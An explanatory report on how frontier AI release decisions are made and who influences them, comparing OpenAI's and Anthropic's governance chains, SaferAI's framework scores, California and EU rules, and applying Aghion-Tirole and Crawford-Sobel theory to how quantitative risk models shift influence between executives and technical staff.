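# Who influences release decisions for frontier AI models, and how quantitative risk models change who takes part

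## What a release decision is and who takes part in it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of other companies build them. Each time one of these companies finishes a model, it has to make a release decision, which covers whether to make the model available, when, to whom and with what safeguards. The company may give access to only a few customers, or not release the model at all.

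The choice is hard because the models are general. A model that helps a company find flaws in its own network can also help a criminal find them. Many developers have therefore published safety frameworks, which are policies that describe how they assess and respond to severe risks. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such frameworks as of December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

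Most of these frameworks rely on tests of what a model can do. Some researchers want companies to also calculate how likely a given harm is and how large it would be, as engineers do for nuclear plants and aircraft. An explicit calculation of this kind is called a quantitative risk model. It would change the basis for release decisions, and it could also change who has a say in them, since only some people can understand the calculation, supply its inputs and dispute it.

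### From the end of training to general release

An evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can stop it from doing. The frameworks that METR compared typically call for evaluations during training (the long computation in which a model learns from data), before deployment and after it. Seven of the twelve frameworks also commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, because a weak test could make a dangerous model look harmless.

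The next people to use the model are usually the company's own staff. Matteo Pistillo and his co-authors at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI systems that deceive or escape control, describe the models in use inside the companies as the real frontier of capability. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figure that about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. Companies have a commercial reason to use models internally, because a model can work there with sensitive data and infrastructure that outside customers never touch, and it can speed up AI research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) treats faster AI research as an advantage too valuable for a company to give up.

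A company may therefore have used a model internally for weeks or months before anyone debates a public launch, and it may never release some models. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public deployment. One participant predicted that a company would keep its large model and sell cheaper models trained to imitate it.

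Publishing evidence about a model is also separate from letting people use it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed detailed test results for its Mythos model, including a large jump in cyber ability, before releasing it.

A company that wants outside users has to choose the form of access. It can admit a short list of vetted organisations, offer the model through a chat product or programming interface that it controls, or publish the model's files for anyone to download. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall files that people have copied. The risk of the same model therefore varies with who uses it and how they reach it, yet *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) found that the safety frameworks of that time had no procedures for choosing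 the form of access. General release, when anyone may sign up, often comes last, and the company can still add safeguards or restrict access afterwards.

Release decisions are rarely a plain yes or no, although nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions under which the company would halt its deployment plans. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as "the last of potentially hundreds of decisions". Earlier decisions include which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. The people who make them may shape the release more than the executive who approves it.

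### The people around the decision

Evaluators test the model and write up the results. Safety teams design the safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, while security teams protect the model's files from theft. Product teams turn the model into something customers will pay for, and they are usually the ones with a launch date to meet. Lawyers look at liability and at what regulators require. Executives weigh all of this against money, computing capacity and what competitors are doing. A board of directors is responsible for overseeing the executives. Outside testers, from government institutes, nonprofits and specialist firms, may get access before launch under an agreement with the company.

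Under Amazon's framework, when a test shows that a model has crossed one of the company's danger levels, the evaluation team reports to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then reviews the safeguards as part of a go/no-go decision. Other companies divide the work differently. Google DeepMind, for instance, has had standing panels of senior experts. According to *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), these panels review finished work and also steer and request new safety research, so they influence what evidence exists.

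AI systems have recently joined the process too. Pistillo and colleagues report that senior people and committees still make the consequential go/no-go decisions, but that AI agents now summarise, filter and analyse evaluation findings. An executive who reads a summary of test results may therefore be reading what one model selected about another. AI also filters material for people in monitoring, though this is not direct evidence about release reviews. At Anthropic, automated monitors that watch AI agents at work flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them.

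### Authority, influence and four ways of taking part

Formal authority is the right, under written rules, to make or overrule a decision. Influence is the difference a person or group makes to the outcome, with or without that right, and it often does not match their formal authority.

Technical staff are the obvious example of influence without authority. According to an essay from Brookings, the Washington think tank, they shape AI in "a thousand subtle ways", though perhaps no single employee can stop a release. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) suggests how such influence works. It draws on interviews with 26 people in a comparable position, who worked or had recently worked on AI ethics at technology companies. They had no authority over products, but they got changes made by pointing to regulation or by presenting an ethical problem as a defect in quality.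 It was much harder to get action on concerns that fitted neither description. None of this evidence is about frontier releases in particular, so it applies by analogy, though the analogy seems close.

Outsiders have less influence over release decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop a launch. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that no federal agency or outside group of experts had any required oversight role. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warned that a company might break no law by releasing a model against its own safety protocol. California has since passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but does not require them to get anyone else's consent before a release.

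"Having a say" is too vague a phrase for what follows from all this. People can participate in a release decision in four ways:

- Seeing: they have access to the evidence, such as test results and the assumptions behind a conclusion.
- Supplying: they contribute some of the evidence, by running a test, reporting an incident or giving an expert estimate.
- Challenging: they dispute the evidence, or what others infer from it.
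- Deciding: they make the choice, or hold the right to overrule it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly want companies to record, for each major decision, who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision beforehand, and who made it.

A person can have one of the four without the others. An outside tester may supply a result without seeing what the company's own tests found, and a director may have a vote but see only a two-page summary. Amazon's procedure, described above, lets several senior people see the evaluation results, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it only 10% on whether the company has designated people to advise and challenge management.

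### A score, a threshold and a risk model

People who discuss AI risk often slide between three different things, and it matters a good deal which one is on the table.

An evaluation score is the result of a test. For example, a model might correctly answer 80% of the questions in an exam on laboratory methods in biology. This score measures the model's performance on the exam but doesn't estimate the harm the model could cause.

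A capability threshold is a described level of ability that triggers extra safeguards or review. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, as METR quotes it, is reached when a model can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model at that level needs robust safeguards before deployment. Someone has to judge whether a score of 80% on an exam amounts to "meaningful" help, and competent people could disagree.

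A quantitative risk model links what the model can do to the probability and size of harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modelling as two jobs that belong together: laying out the causal steps from a source of danger to an actual harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. Here is a toy version with invented numbers. Ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without the AI model and a 2 in 1,000 chance with it, and a success kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is then

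10 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 100 deaths a year without the model, and

10 × 0.002 × 10,000 = 200 deaths a year with it.

The difference, 100 expected deaths a year, is the marginal risk, or the danger the model adds to what would exist anyway. If a competitor's product already gives the same help, the "without" line rises to 200 and the marginal risk drops to zero, although the world is no safer. Whoever picks the baseline therefore has a large influence on the marginal risk estimate.

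The exam score affected that calculation only indirectly, when somebody took it as a reason to believe that the chance of success would double. Touzet and colleagues argue more generally that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, and that on their own they leave out factors such as how attackers behave and how harm would come about.

A company could also set a risk threshold, which fixes in advance how much risk it will accept. If the threshold in the toy case were 50 added deaths a year, the invented model would exceed it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly this order in established risk management, where an organisation sets its criteria, analyses the risk, and then compares the two.

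In a meeting, a lawyer who knows no biology can ask why the toy calculation assumes ten groups when fifty would make the answer five times larger. It would be harder for her to challenge a sentence such as "the risk appears moderate". But very few people can say how many groups are trying, and some of those who can may work with secret intelligence, so supplying the numbers becomes a specialist's task. An engineer whose worry doesn't fit any of the calculation's inputs may have no way to include it. And if the company publishes the result of 100 without the inputs, the public can't check it.

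A risk model can thus widen one form of participation while narrowing another. Judging a particular model requires asking, for each form, who comes in and who drops out compared with how the company decided before. Touzet and colleagues leave open the institutional questions of who should build the models, who should audit them, and how the results should circulate.

### What kinds of evidence exist

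Company documents are the most plentiful source. Besides the safety frameworks, they include system cards, which companies publish with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards, and risk reports, in which a company gives its assessment of the overall risk from its models and its reasons for going ahead. These documents are good evidence of the rules and of what the company was willing to disclose, but weak evidence of who persuaded whom.

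Press reports can establish dates and public statements, and sometimes they uncover a dispute, though their sources often have a side in it. Testimony from current and former staff gives more direct evidence of the meetings, but the people who talk are a small and unusual sample. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives reasons why other staff might keep quiet even with an official reviewer: confidentiality agreements, fear of creating legal liability, and a shared financial interest in the launch.

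Fieldwork, in which researchers interview or observe people at work, is more systematic, and there is a fair amount of it on related subjects. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies handle matters such as fairness, privacy and safety in AI. More than 120 of them reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. The finding is consistent, but it comes mostly from what people told interviewers. Interviews were the main method in 106 studies, while three used contextual inquiry, which involves watching people do their jobs, and two ran controlled experiments. Access to a company can also come with restrictions. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers about risks in AI agents, and an internal committee approved the study but restricted the demographic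 data researchers could collect. Other industries, especially banking and spaceflight, have a longer record of what happens when risk numbers are used in decisions, though they also have far more past data on their risks.

A search of research archives and the web found no study that measures how much influence any group has over release decisions inside a frontier AI company. The search may have missed one, and the companies may hold data of their own. Without this most direct kind of evidence, claims about who has the most influence over these decisions are, for now, inferences from rules, anecdotes and analogies.

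Such a study would need to record what each group wanted before the decision and what changed because of it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish how many decisions they recorded, how many were challenged, and how many changed after a challenge. Those counts would be a start, but they would leave out the engineer who never objected because she expected to lose, and the launch plan that a manager quietly softened because he knew the safety team would object.

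## Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

The published rules are the easiest part of a release decision to study. OpenAI sets out its chain of authority in an appendix to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Anthropic describes its own across several sections of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For five other companies, the table below relies mostly on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in which researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, scored the frameworks as they stood before February 2026. Newer versions may differ. "Unclear" means that the researchers identified no such person or group in their findings on decisions, advice and challenge.

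| Company | Who tests | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Date of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own teams, plus outside testers when OpenAI thinks a launch warrants them | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | The board of directors | April 2025 (rewrite announced August 2026) |
| Anthropic | Its own experts, plus outside parties "as appropriate" | The experts who draft the Risk Report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named for an ordinary report; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some reports | July 2026 |
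| Amazon | An evaluation team | Unclear; the evaluation team reports its results to senior staff | Senior leadership | Unclear | Before February 2026 |
| Microsoft | Its own teams | Unclear | Senior executives with delegated authority | Unclear | Before February 2026 |
| Meta | Its own teams, plus outside experts "where relevant" | Leaders from several disciplines | A leadership team | Unclear | Before February 2026 |
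| Google DeepMind | Its own teams | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Before February 2026 |
| xAI | Its own teams | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | August 2025 |

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, executives make the final decision on an ordinary release, and the people who prepare the evidence cannot block it. The companies differ in how the evidence reaches those executives and in when a board has to agree.

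### OpenAI: from the Safety Advisory Group to the board

The Safety Advisory Group is a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI announced it in the first, trial version of the framework as a way to prepare the company's leadership and board for safety decisions.

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that might help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff then send the group a Capabilities Report containing the results and any context needed to interpret them. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might include experts attacking the model, laboratory studies or tests by an outside organisation. The scores alone don't settle the conclusion, because OpenAI also wants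 "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

If the model has crossed the "High" threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, in which staff list the ways the harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, and the risk that remains. The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI does not define that phrase numerically. The group may recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited launch. OpenAI expects the group to "strive" for recommendations that reduce the risk while disrupting the company as little as possible.

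The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That one person accepts the remaining risk and makes the go/no-go decision. Leadership can also decide without the group, which under the framework has no ability to "filibuster". This rule sensibly prevents the group from stopping a launch by never finishing its review, but it also means that a chief executive who expects an unwelcome recommendation doesn't have to wait for it.

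Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. A member who often recommends against launches therefore relies on the leadership whose launches she opposes to reappoint her. The rules offer little protection to members who object, though this doesn't show that members hold back.

The group probably has more influence earlier in the process. It approves OpenAI's threat models, which are accounts of how a particular ability could lead to severe harm. It also decides borderline cases on whether the framework covers a model, and it can commission opinions from outside experts. If the group leaves a route to harm out of the threat model, staff are unlikely to test for it, so there will probably be no result to debate later. These powers also matter for quantitative risk models, because someone has to choose the causal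 paths before anyone can assign probabilities to them.

The board is the last stage. Its Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can require reports and information from leadership. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary". But neither the committee nor the board has to approve a launch beforehand, so if the directors do nothing, the chief executive's decision stands.

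OpenAI (2026) published the second document in force, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The document mostly keeps the existing chain of authority and refers to the 2025 appendix for the details, but it widens what counts as a serious risk. The 2025 framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas the 2026 framework includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the older framework a year before.

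In the newer document, OpenAI commits to writing down why it finds a model's remaining risk acceptable and to listing foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. A director or engineer who sees one of those conditions occur would have a specific reason to challenge the release. OpenAI also reports there that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from loss of control over AI, and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It does not publish a probability above which it would refuse to launch, so outsiders can't use the estimates to predict a decision.

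These arrangements may not last. In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its existing Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the "Critical" level. But Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that, while the rewrite was still under way, OpenAI's own tests indicated that its Astra model might meet that level for cyber ability.

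OpenAI's blog post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to outside users. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. Under the 2025 rule, the group had to review every deployment that the framework covered. The change may only be loose wording in a blog post, but if the rewritten framework also says "may", the group will have lost an important power, because its review will no longer be required.

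OpenAI has also put its safety department under Mia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish newspaper report of July 2026 based on a memo to employees. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give safety engineers a say in model development and launch decisions much earlier. That is plausible, and changes are easier to make early on. The worry is that safety staff now answer to an executive who is also responsible for research progress. The evidence is a single secondhand report, which isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

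### Anthropic: two executives, a board and a trust

Anthropic's process centres on the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models and some that only employees use. Company experts assess the risks and write a draft, which colleagues check for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. Anthropic "will usually" ask trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any deployment that depends on it can go ahead.

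Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, handles reports of violations, proposes changes to the policy and decides how to interpret it. Established risk management usually separates the people who manage a risk from the people who check on them, and SaferAI's researchers could not tell which role the officer had. They were reading an older version of the policy, but the officer's current duties still include both roles. The policy also has no rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. Both have to approve a report, so presumably either could hold it up.

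The Long-Term Benefit Trust is separate from Anthropic's management and helps choose the company's directors. The Trust and the board of directors ordinarily learn of a decision after the two executives have made it, when they receive it along with the Risk Report and the internal comments. Both can object, but the policy gives neither a vote.

Anthropic's board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report when marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it, "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead. Anthropic expects to argue from marginal risk if it finds that AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry and still wants to proceed.

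It makes sense to require more approval when a company justifies a release by pointing to competitors than when it uses other arguments, because every company can make this argument at once. If three companies each point to the other two, all three can go ahead. Anthropic also has more occasion to use the argument now. Since February 2026 it has treated its full safety recommendations as advice for the whole industry and no longer promises to follow them regardless of what competitors do, because it reasons that a careful company that paused alone would let the least careful companies set the pace.

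OpenAI also allows for an argument from marginal risk. It may lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, find that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions don't add another approver, whereas at Anthropic the same argument brings two more bodies into the decision.

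One weakness in Anthropic's rule is the phrase "major role". The policy doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk played a major role, and the officer who makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation" is one of the two people whose decision would otherwise be final. The board and the Trust would see the report and could dispute the interpretation, but only afterwards.

The approval rule may also leave a gap when Anthropic launches a model between Risk Reports. If the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, the company publishes a separate analysis. The rule mentions Risk Reports but not these separate analyses, so read literally, the two executives could rely on marginal risk to launch a model between reports without approval from the board or the Trust. Anthropic may not intend this, and one added sentence would rule it out.

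Version 3.2 of the policy, in effect since 29 April 2026, strengthened the Trust's position. According to Anthropic (2026), the Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report, it must approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly. The right to request a review seems the most valuable of these changes, because a trustee who doubts the company's account can now get a second opinion from people who do not work for the chief executive. The approval power also makes it harder for the company to choose a friendly reviewer.

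The external review doesn't by itself stop a release. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, then asks for public comments within 30 days, so a model could already be on sale when the comments arrive. The company says it wants to finish the external review before release in future, and may later require this.

The Trust also has no veto over the rules. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. The rules change often, with five versions taking effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A future board could use this process to withdraw the powers that version 3.2 gives the Trust, although directors might hesitate because the Trust helps to choose them.

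### How the frameworks score on challenging management

To compare these documents with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, SaferAI's researchers scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher did the first scoring of the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

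*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored companies in four areas, one of which was governance. The median governance score was 20%, and Anthropic had the highest at 49%. The table gives its results for the seven companies discussed here.

| Company | Governance overall | Rules for go/no-go decisions | Risk committee of managers | Executive risk officer | People who challenge management |
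|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Amazon | 21% | 75% | 10% | 0% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 15% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 50% or more | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |

Most of these companies have described how they make go/no-go decisions, but far fewer have given anyone the job of challenging management before it decides. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on go/no-go rules, while seven scored 10% or less on challenge. No company scored above 50% on challenge. OpenAI scored 50% because of its Safety Advisory Group, even though leadership can bypass the group.

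OpenAI scored 90% for having an advisory committee and 0% for having an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% for the officer and 10% for the committee, since it asked for comments on its executives' conclusions but had no standing group to give advice. A company could have both, and the researchers calculated that one which copied the best governance provision on every criterion would score 75%, so the low scores can't all be due to the novelty of the field.

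Among the others, Microsoft scored highest for specifying who owns a risk (75%), because it delegates authority to designated senior executives. It also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but the researchers gave it no more than 25% for that post because the duties are too vague. Meta mentions a leadership team and consults outside experts "where relevant". Google DeepMind lost marks across its framework for discretionary wording, such as a promise that mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other published rankings place Google DeepMind above Meta because they also count factors such as safety research and system cards.

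These scores measure only what companies wrote, as the researchers acknowledge. Amazon may have many people who argue with management but no written policy about it. A company can also write a good rule and then break it. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card after committing to share evaluation results.

The study's scoring also warrants caution. The criteria come from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that came second on governance, and the study discloses this connection. Anthropic's scores are based on version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, so they don't reflect the Trust's new powers. These concerns do little to weaken the finding on challenge, because the gap there is wide and anyone can check it against the frameworks.

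### What outside rules add

California's Senate Bill 53 requires a company's framework to also cover models that only its own employees use. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The law makes a company's promises binding but doesn't make them stricter. For example, OpenAI's 2025 rules would still allow its chief executive to launch a model without hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. Because firmer rules are easier to break, the law may give company lawyers a reason to write "may" instead of "will" in these frameworks.

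It is also unclear how far the law applies to the companies' rules about who decides. OpenAI's official framework for California is the 2026 document, which refers to the 2025 appendix only for "additional detail" on deployment governance. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" and addresses the law's requirements in separate compliance documents. Both companies therefore give their fullest account of who may approve or reverse a release outside the documents they wrote to comply with the law. A court might still hold a company to that account, but there is no guarantee that it would.

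Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The EU rules have brought a second board into OpenAI's process. OpenAI makes its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the Code, and the subsidiary's board of directors exercises "systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes. Important changes to the 2026 framework go to these directors as well as to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not specify whether the Irish directors could stop a European launch that the chief executive had approved. Without that power, their role would be closer to seeing and challenging decisions than to making them.

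Governments may also take part before a launch even when no law requires it. Yeniçağ mentions in passing that OpenAI released GPT-5.6, shortly before July 2026, after getting approval from official authorities. This is thin evidence, because the sentence doesn't name the authorities or describe the approval. Axios observed in September that no federal agency had a required role in the release of GPT-6 Astra. If officials did approve GPT-5.6, they therefore more likely did so through an arrangement with OpenAI than under a general licensing system. Either side could presumably end such an arrangement. OpenAI's written rules give officials a smaller role, as one of several sources of feedback on which risks to track.

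Anthropic believes the best arrangement for the industry would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether those analyses are good enough, possibly through national regulation. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's own analyses are good enough.

### A veto that depends on what the board hears

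The power to overrule a release decision is of little use to directors who never learn of a reason to overrule it. Executives employ the people who run the tests, receive the recommendation first, and usually prepare the papers for board meetings. A director who sees a tidy summary the day before a launch has little practical ability to veto it.

In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its Safety and Security Committee "performs oversight of major model releases". Under the framework, the committee can demand reports and the company keeps a record of the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, so directors who ask for the group's original recommendation should be able to get it.

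However, the committee has to know to ask. It is entitled to information "from OpenAI Leadership", the same person whose decision it may want to question. The rules do not require that person to tell the committee when the decision goes against the group's recommendation, or when the group never made one. Notifying the committee automatically in those two cases would answer much of the objection without slowing any launch on which the group and leadership agreed.

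On paper, Anthropic handles this better. Its board and Trust receive the internal criticism together with the report, so they can see where the company's own experts disagreed. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, which makes it risky for an executive to give the directors a misleading one. The Trust can also call in outside reviewers. However, these checks usually come after the executives have decided, and they rely on trustees being willing to use their powers.

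A veto can affect decisions even if it is rarely used. A chief executive who expects hard questions from the board may delay a launch or strengthen its safeguards without any director having to object. This works only if the executive believes that bad news would reach the board anyway. In other high-risk industries, internal auditors give the board a second source of information, since they check the company's risk management and don't depend on the managers who run it. Seven of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, and Anthropic scored 25%. Anthropic now also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers check only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

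## How technical staff influence decisions they do not make

An executive who approves a release usually knows less about the AI model than the people who tested it, which gives technical staff some influence even without a vote. They can choose which tests to run and how to report the results, and recommend what to do. If leaders reject their advice, they can protest or resign. Protests and resignations attract the most attention, but testing, reporting and advice probably matter more in an ordinary release. There is little public record of this influence, so the argument that it matters rests partly on economic theory.

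### Real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes the right to decide from real authority, meaning "effective control over decisions". In its theory, a leader and a staff member face several possible projects that look identical at first. Each can work to find out what the projects would bring. The leader succeeds with probability E and the staff member with probability e.

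If the leader is informed, she picks her favourite project, whatever anyone recommends. If she is uninformed and the member of staff is informed, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead, because at least one is bad enough that choosing blindly would be foolish. The member of staff therefore determines which project is chosen with probability (1 − E) × e.

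Suppose leaders understand the evidence about a new AI model well enough to judge it themselves in 30% of release decisions, and staff do in 80%. Staff settle the decisions that they can judge and leaders cannot, which is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, or 56%. If the company then introduces a quantitative risk model that leaders can read, and this lets leaders judge the evidence in 70% of decisions, the staff share falls to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, or 24%. Staff then settle fewer than half as many decisions as before, although their knowledge and the formal rules have not changed.

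This may not be bad for staff, because leaders who judge for themselves might make the choice that staff wanted anyway. In a special case of the theory, leaders and staff prefer the same option with some fixed probability. If that probability is 0.9, staff get the outcome they want 83% of the time before the risk model is introduced and 87% of the time afterwards. If it is 0.5, their success rate falls from 71% to 59%. Staff do equally well before and after when it is 0.8, which is also the probability that staff are informed. A safety team whose leaders mostly share its aims therefore has little reason to worry about giving them a document they can understand.

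The same comparison determines whether staff would want to write such a document. Aghion and Tirole consider a subordinate who can share information that makes it easier for his boss to investigate. He shares it if their aims are close enough, but does better to withhold it if they are far apart, because a well-informed boss would overrule him more often. A team that expects to be overruled once its analysis is understood therefore has a reason to leave that analysis hard to follow. This needn't be deliberate, since a long technical appendix stays hard to follow unless someone simplifies it.

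Aghion and Tirole also assume that the leader's and staff's interests partly overlap. An uninformed leader follows advice because, on average, the option staff prefer is better for her than doing nothing. If she believed that staff wanted something harmful to her, she would ignore them. When staff can supply evidence that she can check, she can instead refuse to approve anything until they rule out the worst outcome. OpenAI's requirement for a Safeguards Report before some launches works a little like this.

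The theory fits release decisions poorly in one respect, because it holds that nothing happens when nobody is informed, while a company with a launch date may well launch anyway. Staff also include more than one group. Product managers have specialist knowledge too, and an executive who can't understand the safety evidence may defer to them instead.

### How leaders' knowledge affects staff effort

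So far the staff's 80% has stayed fixed, but Aghion and Tirole expect it to fall as leaders learn more. Investigation takes effort, and staff benefit from it only when leaders don't overrule them. Staff therefore keep investigating until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − E) × b, where b is their gain from getting their favourite outcome.

How far effort falls depends on how quickly its burden rises. If the burden rises with the square of e, effort is proportional to 1 − E, and the staff figure drops from 0.8 to about 0.34 when leaders' knowledge rises from 0.3 to 0.7. This curve and the numbers here are invented.

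| Who understands the evidence | Before the risk model | With the risk model, same staff effort | With the risk model, less staff effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders, who judge for themselves | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Only staff, whose advice leaders follow | 56% | 24% | 10% |
| Nobody | 14% | 6% | 20% |

In the last column, leaders are much better informed than before, but it is more common for nobody at the company to be informed. I don't expect so large a fall in practice, because companies pay evaluators to test models and many evaluators care about the result. But leaders get most of what they know about a risk model from the people who build it, so if those people put in less work, the leaders' figure would fall too.

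Aghion and Tirole note that closer monitoring makes people behave better when everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct. An example is an executive checking whether a team ran a required test. But monitoring discourages staff from open-ended work, such as looking for a danger that isn't on anyone's list.

Leaders also rely on staff more when they are short of time. In the theory, a boss with many subordinates investigates each proposal less, and an urgent decision gets only a cursory look. A subordinate whose proposal isn't in the boss's interest may submit it late, so a sensible boss would examine late proposals more closely. By the same reasoning, an executive would do well to examine a reassuring safety summary more closely if it arrives just before a launch.

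### Choosing tests and wording advice

In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and published some detail on how much freedom its staff have in choosing tests. Staff had changed the tasks the policy specified for testing whether a model could work autonomously, and Anthropic judged the new tasks to be stronger evidence. Some tests had also left out basic methods for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of many attempts. Anthropic thought these omissions were unlikely to have made it underestimate its models by much. Its internal report disclosed them, but to make use of the disclosure an executive would have needed to know why they mattered.

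Anthropic then changed its rules in the testers' favour. It lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance board approval to be practical. That is a good reason, but the change leaves the choice of evidence with people who work for the executives.

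When staff describe results to an executive whose aims differ from theirs, detail can get lost. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses an adviser who knows some quantity and a decision-maker who has to act on it. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the decision-maker can't check it.

If an evaluator wants slightly more caution than the executive does, she gains by slightly overstating every risk, as long as he takes her figures at face value. The executive knows this, so he discounts what she tells him and doesn't believe her precise figures. She can still credibly tell him which range the risk falls in.

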